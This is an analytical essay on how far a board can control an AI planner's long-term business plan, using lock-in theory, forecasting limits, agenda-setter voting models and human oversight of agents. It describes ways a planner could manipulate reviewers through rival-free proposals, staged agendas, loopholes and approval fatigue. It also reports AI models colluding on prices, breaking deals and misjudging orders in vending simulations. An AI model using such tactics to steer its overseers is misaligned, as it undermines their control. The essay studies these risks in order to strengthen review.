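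Many findings of this type may be weaker than they look. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in wealth, climate and much else, so several hundred districts provide far less independent evidence than several hundred unrelated cases. Two quantities that vary smoothly across a map can also appear closely related by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the main historical variable with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern data better than the real history did.

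Dell's comparison across a boundary is less exposed to this problem than a comparison of whole countries or continents, but it may not be free of it. Historians may also have picked this boundary because it still seems to matter, much as economists picked reactors and keyboards. The mita is reasonable evidence that some differences last for two centuries, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

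### Lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) assesses long-term changes by their significance, persistence and contingency, and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder give the idea a more formal treatment. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depends on the decision in question, given what would have happened otherwise. In a simple version, one multiplies them:

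value of the decision = value per year × years × share of those years due to the decision.

Suppose the battery company adopts repairable modules and they remain standard for 60 years. If regulators would have required them 15 years later anyway, the company's decision accounts for only the first 15 of those years.

Lock-in increases persistence, but it doesn't always increase contingency. If some firm was going to close the battery market within five years whatever this company did, the market will be locked in for a long time, but the board's decision will hardly have affected it. A locked-in outcome can also lack significance, as the QWERTY keyboard may.

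Most human institutions eventually change because their members die, disagree or reinterpret the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes. Digital systems can store a detailed description of values and correct any copying errors. Later systems could consult an exact copy of an early one about how to apply the rules to a new situation. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution built on such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

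The claim is that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it. The condition about power is also demanding, because an institution that never changes its goals can still lose to a rival. A very rigid system might respond badly to dangers its designers hadn't foreseen, and creative people living under it would have reasons to look for a way out. But if the argument is right, the chance of a break could fall over time, and the washout argument doesn't cover that case.

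### Futures that look good

The choice between plans could matter in the long run even if every plan a careful reviewer would approve eventually leads to a rich and peaceful world. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that such a world could still fall far short of what was possible.

They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia has at least 90% of its value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. They measure value by gambles. A eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if an even gamble between the eutopia and near-term extinction is better than having the other future for certain. On this scale extinction counts as zero, so a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is worth at least

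0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54,

which is better than any future that isn't mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Many people would refuse to accept a 40% risk of extinction to improve on this. By the essay's definition, if they are right to refuse, this future is worth at least 54% of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that it is probably correct.

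They describe several ways in which a common-sense utopia could lose most of its potential value without its inhabitants noticing:

- It could be far smaller than it might have been. A galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them.
- If digital minds have moral status, their owners might treat them as ordinary software. Alternatively, people might give them full voting rights and lose control of society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way.
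- People might pursue the wrong kind of wellbeing, such as constant pleasure without knowledge or friendship, or the reverse if only pleasure matters.

The essay treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one low factor can make the total low even if the others are high. A future that scores 100% on nine factors and 5% on a tenth is worth 5% of the maximum, but it would be worth 90.5% if the factors were averaged. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on whether values multiply, and someone who thinks freedom and happiness are good whatever else goes wrong has reason to doubt that they do.

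How value increases with scale also matters. If value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, any future that stays on one planet loses nearly all the value possible, but if it levels off at some population, a small future could be close to the best in terms of scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views with and without an upper limit on value and find that most of the plausible ones are demanding in some way. Moral views also differ about which futures are best, so a planner that aimed at the best future on one view could end up very far from the best on another.

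One reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that the factors range only from zero to one, so their product can never be negative, yet people could easily create a future that is worse than nothing. It also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have 10^−20 times the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future far more important than surviving to see it. This could equally be a reason to distrust the model. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a defender of the framing warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value isn't necessarily barren or neutral, and could even be much better than today's world.

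The choice between plans would matter in the long run only if a flaw of this sort also lasted, and inhabitants who discovered it might correct it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's clearest example of a flaw that would be hard to correct comes from the settlement of space, where the first settlers might claim nearly all the resources that anyone could ever reach.

### The battery plan after a century

The effects of most of the battery company's 40 decisions seem likely to fade. Prices and suppliers will change within a few years. If a battery lasts 15 years, it will be replaced six or seven times in a century, and each replacement is a chance to switch from sealed packs to repairable modules. Factory sites may last longer because towns and suppliers grow up around them. The choice of sites will affect where some people live and work in a hundred years, but probably not how well people live overall.

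It is harder to judge whether leasing would last. Each contract expires, so leasing should fade if customers come to dislike it. But a utility that owns millions of batteries has money to spend on lobbying, and it may persuade a government to make household ownership difficult. Leasing could then create an institution that outlasts the leases themselves, as happened with landowners and roads in Peru.

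The data standard is the most likely to last a century. Households replace their batteries at different times, and each new battery has to work with the equipment already there, so the standard can last much longer than any one battery. It matters most whether one organisation can decide who connects to the network and when the batteries discharge. The technical format itself may matter no more than a keyboard layout.

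Even here, the board's choice may have a modest effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one firm will still control the network in a century if this company chooses closed software, and a 7% chance if it chooses open software, since a rival might still close the market. Because the outcome affects the electricity supply of millions of homes, that difference of three percentage points could matter more than all the decisions about depots and suppliers, whose effects will have almost disappeared by then.

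The numbers would be higher if the plan gave an AI system permanent authority to run the batteries under fixed instructions, because such a system would not retire or gradually forget its original purpose. But a battery company lacks the military and economic power that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument requires, and a government could still order it to open its software.

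## Whether anyone can foresee where a plan leads

Suppose closed software raises the chance of a monopoly over home batteries from 7% to 10%. A planner that wants the monopoly must know that closed software has this effect to choose it on purpose. Similarly, if eight plans each lead to a different class of outcome, the choice of plan determines which class occurs, but a planner that can't tell where each plan leads can do no better than choose at random.

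### Bits between plan and outcome

Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let G be the outcome class the planner is aiming for, P the approved plan and Y the class that results. If the planner can affect the result only through its choice of plan, then

I(G; Y) ≤ I(P; Y) ≤ min{ H(P), H(Y) },

where H is entropy, the quantity behind the effective number of plans. The middle term is the information that the choice of plan carries about the outcome. It can't exceed the entropy of the plans or of the outcomes, so a planner choosing between two plans has at most one bit, however many futures are possible. The left-hand term measures steering. If the planner knows what is in the eight envelopes, both terms can reach 3 bits. If it picks blindly, the left-hand term is zero.

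If the eight classes are equally likely, a planner with perfect foresight controls all 3 bits. A less able planner might get the class it aims for half the time, with its misses spread evenly over the other seven. Someone who knows its aim is then still uncertain about the result by

H(Y | G) = 0.5 × log2(2) + 0.5 × log2(14) ≈ 2.4 bits,

which leaves about 0.6 bits of steering. Other hit rates give these figures:

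| How often the planner gets the class it aims for | Bits of steering |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (pure chance) | 0 |
| 20% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 100% | 3 |

The number of bits falls quickly as foresight gets worse, but the planner in the third row still makes its preferred future four times as likely as chance would. Even the planner in the second row, which can barely steer any single company, could shift an industry quite reliably if it advised many companies. Among 1,000 companies with independent results, a hit rate of 20% would put about 200 in the preferred class, give or take 13 or so, instead of 125.

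### The Music Lab experiment

People's choices are hard to predict, partly because people watch what others choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied this by running the same market several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most of the participants were recruited from a site popular with American teenagers.

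The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group and the rest, in equal shares, to eight separate "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors to a world could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. In the first version, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs first, and the chance that a visitor listened to the top song rose from about 20% to almost 50%.

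Social influence made the songs' success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report values between 0.28 and 0.42 for the eight worlds in the first version and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the second. The second version's independent group had a value of 0.19.

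It also made success harder to predict. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both versions, this difference was significantly larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. It was about 50% larger in the second version than in the first, although an increase of that size could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

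The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but results for the songs in between varied widely. *Popularity Is Random* quotes the researchers' example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song with one of the five highest ranks for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. Knowing the songs' quality therefore helped a great deal, but a forecaster who predicted a top-five finish for each of those songs would still have been wrong half the time.

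Averages were much easier to predict. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all eight worlds, the correlation between the two versions of the experiment was 0.93. They ran a third version with 2,930 people who were older and more international, and the correlation between the second and third versions was only 0.52. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. A good forecast therefore required knowing the audience as well as the songs.

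The cause of the unpredictability is open to dispute. Coco Krumme and colleagues, whose reanalysis of the data is described by MIT News, suggest that how the researchers organised the test sites may matter as much as social influence. On either explanation, nobody could have predicted which song would win in a particular world, but a designer could reasonably have guessed that listing popular songs first would concentrate downloads on fewer songs. Similarly, a planner might foresee that a closed data standard will lead to a dominant battery firm without knowing which firm.

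### What reviewers predicted about research ideas

A board approving a ten-year plan is making a forecast of its own, namely that the plan will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the study in which researchers carried out ideas from human experts and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a rare test of such forecasts. One set of experts had scored the written proposals. The researchers then spent an average of 103 hours each on carrying them out, and a second set of 58 experts scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* gives these average scores out of ten:

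| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored 1.2 points higher on effectiveness than the human ideas. After the projects were carried out, the human ideas scored 0.7 points higher, though with only 43 projects this reversal could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell.

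The early scores were also a poor guide to which individual ideas would succeed. Among the 24 AI ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17, and among the 19 human ideas it was 0.02. For excitement about the AI ideas it was negative, at −0.32. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r carries

−½ log2(1 − r²)

bits, which is about 0.02 bits for r = 0.17. With so few ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.54, but even that would amount to only a quarter of a bit.

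Some of this is noise, because different people gave the two scores and experts often disagree about the same project. But the written comments suggest the reviewers were also judging different things. Those who read proposals tended to assume the method would work, and one of them wrote that the idea's merit depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Those who saw the results considered whether the method had beaten simpler ones, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

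The AI proposals also contained mistakes about what was possible. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six called for studies with human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main result.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, so reviewers may do better or worse with other kinds of plan. The study also tested only the reviewers' foresight, since nobody asked Claude, the planner, to predict which of its ideas would succeed. The researchers propose training models on the results of past projects to estimate how well an idea will work before anyone carries it out. A planner with such a model could find the ideas that reviewers overrate, and might submit them or hold them back depending on its goals.

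### Shops run by AI systems

Researchers can restart a simulated business from the same position and see how far the results differ when an AI system runs it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. Each model ran the business five times, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, the highest of any model tested. But only three of its five runs made money, and the worst ended with $476, so the three profitable runs must have averaged nearly $3,400. In its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then announced that it was closing the business and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. Every model had at least one run that went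 off course, and Backlund and Petersson found that the models rarely recovered.

Knowing the model, its instructions and its starting cash was therefore not enough to predict whether a run would make money. But these models are old, and much of the variation came from blunders that a more capable planner would avoid. A shop that is restocked on time every week should have more predictable results than one that is sometimes restocked late.

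Newer tests are longer and more complicated. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The main score is the average of five runs, so a model that always earns a moderate sum can score the same as one that alternates between success and failure. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

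Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and emailed each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Competition of this kind makes results harder to foresee, because the outcome of a pricing plan depends on whether rivals keep to their agreements.

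In the most recent test, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), five AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each managed a network of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Customer demand was hidden, deliveries took three days and every visit to a machine cost money. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that ordered stock by fixed rules. The agents had trouble using what they learned from sales to improve later decisions.

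The simulator used in this test shows that details are much harder to forecast than totals. Shi and colleagues fitted it to sales records from real vending machines and checked it against eight later weeks of sales from 67 of them. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. But for one machine in one week, its error was typically about 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks.

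A real shop can't start again from the same position. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic then upgraded the system and changed the set-up for a second phase, so comparing the two phases can't show how much of the first result was due to luck. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real machines in different offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is closer to a repeated experiment, but each office has its own customers, and some offices use one AI agent while others use several.

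### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts affect the events they describe. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine asking a highly trusted oracle about the stock market. Whether it predicted a rise or a fall in prices, people would buy or sell accordingly and make the prediction come true.

Let r(q) be the result that follows when the oracle announces the forecast q. A self-fulfilling forecast is one for which

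r(q) = q,

and there may be several. Suppose electricians stock whichever battery standard they expect to win. If the planner announces that closed systems will take 90% of the market, they do, and if it announces 10%, they take 10%. Both forecasts would earn a perfect score for accuracy. A board that checks the planner's record will find it flawless in either case, and the record can't show why the planner gave one forecast and not the other.

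Rubi and Johannes worry that a system scored on accuracy would favor whichever future is easiest to predict. Such a future may be bad, and in the extreme case everyone in it is dead. Choosing the best of the self-fulfilling forecasts instead would require the system to have good values, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

One proposed remedy is to have the oracle predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Developers could hide a small, random share of its answers until the outcome is known and train it only on those. This is slow and expensive, and it may fail when people ask the same question in several ways, because they then learn the hidden answer anyway. It may also fail when there are two oracles. If each one ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast, the only stable answers are again the self-fulfilling ones.

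Experimental evidence suggests that false forecasts can come true in this way. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed some of the 12,207 participants in an online music market the songs' popularity in reverse, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market as a whole did not fully reverse, so forecasts have some, but not unlimited, power to create their own outcomes.

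Forecasts about plans are also hard to check because people see the results only of the plan they choose. Suppose a planner tells the board that leasing will succeed and selling will fail. If the board chooses leasing, it can test only the first forecast. The planner could be badly wrong about selling, or dishonest about it, and still have a perfect record.

### How far a better planner could see

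Salganik and colleagues conclude that when people influence each other, no amount of skill or information can make the outcome fully predictable. Two worlds with the same songs and the same kinds of visitors produced different winners, so no single forecast made before anyone arrived could have been right about both. A company faces similar uncertainty about its customers, its rivals and, over long periods, nearly everything else.

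The opposing view is that human foresight is so poor that a much better planner would have plenty of room to improve before it reached any such limit. The experts' scores for research ideas support this, at least for new ideas on paper. Both views can be right. In an invented example, a plan leads to the intended result only if ten developments in a row go as expected. Reviewers predict each one correctly 80% of the time. A superhuman planner would be right every time, except that 5% of the developments at each step are pure chance. The probability of predicting the whole sequence is

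0.80^10 ≈ 11% for the reviewers and 0.95^10 ≈ 60% for the planner.

No forecaster could be right more than 60% of the time, but the planner is still more than five times as likely to be right as the reviewers are. This gap matters more for steering than the 60% limit does, because if the reviewers could foresee what the planner can, they could choose between the outcomes themselves.

Nobody knows how large the gap would be over ten years. No AI system available in October 2026 has existed that long, so none can have a tested record of ten-year forecasts. A model released this year has had at most nine months for its predictions to be tested. Testing it on older events is a weak substitute, since its training data may describe them. The shop simulations cover at most a year, and even there most agents in the latest test did worse than fixed rules. This is evidence against strong business foresight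 in those agents, but not against foresight in a much more capable future system.

A planner may also need less foresight than the ten-step example suggests. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it responds to the temperature as it changes. If the board keeps asking the same planner for advice, the planner can revise its plan every few months and needs to predict only that far ahead. In the Music Lab, someone who could adjust the order of the songs each day would probably have had a much better chance of making "Lockdown" a hit than someone who had to set everything up in advance.

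Some consequences are also plain from the plan itself. If the battery company leases every battery for ten years and survives, it will own many batteries in year ten. It is harder to predict whether rivals will copy the leases, and harder still to predict whether the company will use its position to keep competitors off the network.

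## How far review can narrow the set

A board can control the outcome without choosing a single plan. Identifying one of the 1.2 × 10^13 plans that pass for the battery company would take about 44 yes-or-no questions, even if each one halved the set. But if the board cares only about the eight outcome classes, it needs just three questions, one each about ownership, repair and software. If the classes are equal in size, about 1.5 trillion plans fit the board's three answers, and it has no reason to prefer one of them over another.

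This is the best argument for review, and it doesn't require reviewers to be as capable as the planner or to read more than a few plans. Three well-chosen questions would leave the planner with almost no influence, even though it could still choose from an enormous number of plans.

The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask. Suppose that only three of the 40 decisions affect the outcome class and the board doesn't know which three. If it examines 20 decisions picked at random, it has a 12% chance of covering all three. It would need to examine 32 to have a 50% chance. Most ways of improving review either help the board find the right questions or protect it when it misses one.

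### Stricter criteria

Once the board has found a good question, it can turn the answer into a criterion. If it requires that other firms' software can connect to the battery, it eliminates four of the eight classes. Requiring profit by year six instead of year seven might remove just as many plans but leave some in all eight classes, just as some rules for electoral maps reduce the number of possible maps without determining who wins.

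Every criterion also excludes some good plans. A board that insists on open software rules out plans in which a single operator restores power quickly after a blackout. Reviewers reject other good plans by mistake. If they wrongly reject 10% of good plans on each of ten criteria, independently, only 0.9^10, or about 35%, survive. That hardly matters when trillions of plans could pass, but a planner that has found only 20 good ones would be left with about seven.

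A plan can also meet a criterion without giving the board what it wanted. The company could satisfy a rule about openness by publishing its data standard, then charge rivals so much for certification that none of them connects. The board can add a rule about fees, but a planner with better foresight may find the next loophole before the board does.

### A rival plan on the table

A board that sees only one plan has to compare that plan with what happens if the board rejects it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation for public spending. An official or committee, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level, usually set by law. The setter knows what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible.

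The same reasoning applies to the battery company. Suppose the planner wants the company to own as many of its customers' batteries as possible. The board would like it to own 50%, and dislikes a higher share as much as an equally distant lower one. If the board rejects the plan, the company will own 20%. The board then accepts a share x if x is at least as close to its ideal as the fallback q:

|x − 50| ≤ |q − 50|.

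With a fallback of 20%, the board accepts anything from 20% to 80%. The planner proposes 80%, which leaves the board no better off than if it had refused. If someone also offers a plan for 45%, the board will accept only 45% to 55%.

| Best alternative to the planner's proposal | What the board accepts | The most the planner can get |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback of 5% | 5% to 95% | 95% |
| Fallback of 20% | 20% to 80% | 80% |
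| Rival plan at 75% | 25% to 75% | 75% |
| Rival plan at 45% | 45% to 55% | 55% |

One rival plan at 45% reduces the acceptable range from 60 percentage points to 10, even if the board doesn't understand the planner's motives or notice anything wrong with its proposal. But a rival plan at 75% helps very little. Two planners that both want the company to own more batteries, and don't care which of them the board chooses, have no reason to offer anything close to 50%. If each wanted its own plan to win, one could beat a proposal of 80% with 78%, the other could reply with 76%, and so on towards the board's ideal. Drexler's competing planners are supposed to behave like this. The competition will still be weak if the planners share habits, as separate language models often seem to.

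Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry" for alternative proposals. For a ten-year business plan, anyone proposing an alternative needs the company's data and the resources to write a serious proposal, so each extra plan costs money and takes time. Their 1978 paper leaves open whether competition to set the agenda would bring spending all the way to what the median voter wants or let the setter keep some of its power.

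In the model, a stronger right to refuse can also backfire. Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a replacement even though every voter would prefer a cheaper one. Similarly, most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without voter approval. When officials need approval for all taxes, a refusal means no service at all, and voters will accept a very high budget to avoid that.

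In Oregon, a school district's fallback was the amount it could raise without a vote. This depended on the district's spending in 1916, so it varied widely between districts and was zero in many. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a higher fallback would spend less, other things being equal, but they were still developing a statistical test when they published.

Requiring more votes for approval doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) studies an agenda setter who keeps making proposals to voters with private information until they accept one. A higher voting threshold can let the setter gain more.

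These results rest on strong assumptions. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) says his and Romer's model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The model also covers only one quantity, which the board cares about and can see. If the plans for 45% and 80% both use closed software, the board learns nothing about software by comparing them. It can then vote clearly for one plan without deciding the most important question. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) likewise argues that if a ballot omits the options people like most, the vote measures agreement on the wrong question.

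### Critics that look further ahead

An AI critic of the kind described in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* could help by flagging the decisions that will still matter in 20 years for the board to review. Even a mediocre critic would be useful. Suppose it has a 90% chance of flagging each of the three important decisions, and wrongly flags 20% of the other 37. It will flag about ten decisions, most of them false alarms, but there is a 73% chance that they include all three important ones, compared with about 1% for ten decisions picked at random. The board could then read about a quarter of the plan and usually cover every decision that determines the outcome class.

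More critics would help if their mistakes were independent. If each critic missed 10% of important decisions, three critics would all miss the same one only once in a thousand times. But suppose four-fifths of each critic's misses concern effects that none of them can foresee. All three would then miss about 8% of important decisions, and a hundred critics would do no better. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together. The critics' ten-year forecasts would also be as untested as the planner's.

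A board that can't check a forecast can still learn something from who makes it. Lupia (1992) models voters in roughly the board's position, who understand the status quo better than the new proposal and don't know what the agenda setter wants. The model also includes credible endorsements. If a critic the board set up to look for monopolies supports a plan with closed software, its support is better evidence than support from a critic that approves nearly everything.

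Critics can also influence the people they advise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research finding that people tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A board could reduce this effect by listing the outcomes it cares about before it reads any plans or criticisms. This takes an afternoon, but the list only covers outcomes the board can think of by itself.

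### Approval in stages

The board could approve one year at a time instead of all ten at once. It would see some results before each new decision, and it could stop a plan that was going badly. But more frequent reviews would delay the work. If every review takes three weeks and work stops in the meantime, annual reviews take 30 weeks over the ten years, and quarterly reviews take more than two years.

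Committees that approve a plan in stages face a further problem. The table shows how three board members rank four versions of a plan, A to D. The example comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which uses different labels.

| Board member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | C | B |
| 2 | C | B | A | D |
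| 3 | B | A | D | C |

The company starts with A, and the planner wants D. The planner proposes three changes in turn. Members 2 and 3 vote to replace A with B, members 1 and 2 vote to replace B with C, and members 1 and 3 vote to replace C with D. A majority approves each change, but all three members prefer A to D.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers plans with two or more issues that can vary continuously, where each voter has an ideal position and prefers proposals closer to it. It proves that someone who controls the agenda can get from any position to any other through a series of majority votes, unless some position can't be beaten by majority vote, which is very unlikely. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to more general preferences.

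In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) set out several conditions that the theorem needs. The person who controls the agenda must know everyone's preferences. At each step, voters must vote for the option they prefer without considering what comes next, even when they are almost indifferent between the two options. There must also be no limit on how many steps the series takes or how far apart the proposals are.

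Feld and colleagues show that the last condition matters a lot in practice. They draw every line that has no more than half the voters' ideal positions on either side. If all the lines cross at one point, no proposal can beat that point. Usually they don't. McKelvey and others call the smallest circle that touches all the lines the yolk, and its size shows how far the voters are from having such a point. When the yolk is small, moving a plan away from the centre takes a long series of proposals that often swing from one side to the other. This is even harder if each proposal may change the plan only slightly. A board whose members mostly agree would therefore be hard to lead very far, and would probably notice the swings.

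Looking ahead doesn't always protect voters. Ali and colleagues consider voters who foresee every later vote and a setter (here, the planner) who can choose each proposal after seeing the results so far. With three rounds in the example above, the members know that approving B will eventually lead to D, and that rejecting it will lead to C because the planner will still have two rounds left. Members 1 and 3 prefer D to C, so they approve B. Everyone would rather keep A, but they cannot commit to rejecting the later proposals.

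Ali and colleagues find that a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in standard models with three or more issues. Deadlines are important to the result, because in earlier studies they cite, the setter has much less power when negotiations can continue indefinitely.

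A final vote between the surviving proposal and the status quo gives a good deal of protection. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally includes one. In the example, D would then face A and lose unanimously. Only B can beat A, so B is the most the planner could get. A member with a veto could also block the series, but might block good changes too. Controlling the order of votes can also help a board. According to *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026), when some position is stable, a voting procedure can be designed to reach it from any starting point.

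### Small losses add up

McKelvey's theorem does not apply to a single reviewer with consistent preferences. If she approves only changes she considers improvements, she cannot end up with a plan she considers worse than the original.

In practice, she may let small losses pass because she doesn't notice them or doesn't think they are worth an argument. Suppose she approves changes every month for ten years, and each one makes the plan 1% worse by her own standards. After 120 approvals the plan is worth

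0.99^120 ≈ 30%

of its original value to her. Small steps make it harder to lead a divided committee away from the centre, but they make it easier to mislead a tolerant reviewer.

She can prevent most of this by comparing each version with the original plan instead of the previous month's. If she allows a total loss of 5%, she will refuse the sixth change. This requires good records, and the original plan becomes a less useful standard as circumstances change. The rule will also reject some changes that lose value now to gain it later.

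Staged approval can also make the fallback worse. Before the battery company has spent anything, refusing a plan might leave it owning 20% of the batteries. After two years of building depots and hiring staff for leasing, stopping could leave it with empty depots and very few customers, and the board might consider that as bad as owning 5%. By the earlier calculation, the board would then accept anything up to 95%. Each approval can weaken the board's position at the next one, even if nobody intended it. A planner trying to increase leasing would have a reason to put the most specialised spending first.

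### Keeping steps reversible

The company can protect the fallback by preferring steps it can undo. It could rent depots before buying them, or build batteries with closed software that an update can open later. Zhu and Cai treat reversible, human-approved action as a middle ground between only giving advice and changing the world directly. They recommend widening an AI system's authority only when evidence shows that people can trace its actions, detect failures and recover from them safely.

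Reversibility removes fewer plans than a strict criterion does, because the board can try closed software without accepting it forever. It usually costs something, though. Suppose an updatable design adds $4 million to the company's costs, there is a 10% chance that the board will later want to open the software, and opening it would then be worth $60 million. The expected benefit is

0.10 × $60 million = $6 million,

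so the design is worth buying. But if there is only an even chance that anyone will notice the problem and act on it, the expected benefit falls to $3 million, and the company would do better to save the money. Being able to reverse a decision is worth little if nobody is watching for reasons to do so.

Some good plans depend on commitment. A supplier may refuse to build a cell factory for a customer that can leave at a month's notice, and a town may not train electricians for a battery that might be removed. Reviewers who strongly prefer reversible steps would reject these plans or approve weaker versions that fail.

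Checking whether each step is reversible can also miss hard-to-reverse effects that build up outside the company. The board can reverse the software decision with an update, but by then utilities may have bought equipment that works only with the closed system, and rivals may have left the market. Leases can likewise add up to lasting political influence, even though each one expires.

### Choices left to execution

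All these methods apply to the summary of the plan that the board sees. The more detailed version described earlier had 400 decisions, each with the equivalent of 1.5 options, so choosing one option for each takes about 234 bits. A summary that settles 40 of these decisions accounts for only 23 bits, and whoever carries out the plan makes the other 360 decisions. Most of those will not affect the outcome class, but if even one in a hundred does, the board has left three or four important decisions to others, about as many as it settled itself.

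The board could demand a fuller plan, but it would take longer to review. At 15 minutes per decision, a plan with 40 decisions takes ten hours and one with 400 takes 100 hours. A very detailed plan would also commit the company to choices it could make better later, once it knows more about its customers. Even a plan like that would leave some choices open. When AI agents tried to reproduce published results, the written methods they followed also did not cover every step.

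Alternatively, the system could ask for approval as it carries out the plan. Answering 200 requests a day at two minutes each would take a reviewer nearly seven hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also discuss research on experienced software developers who supervised coding agents and treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A reviewer who assumes this approves the execution without checking it.

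Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time, because people who rely on automated systems lose some of the skills they need to check those systems. They recommend pauses that make the reviewer think, staff rotation, and training to recognise fatigue. Each measure gives up some of the speed that made the system attractive.

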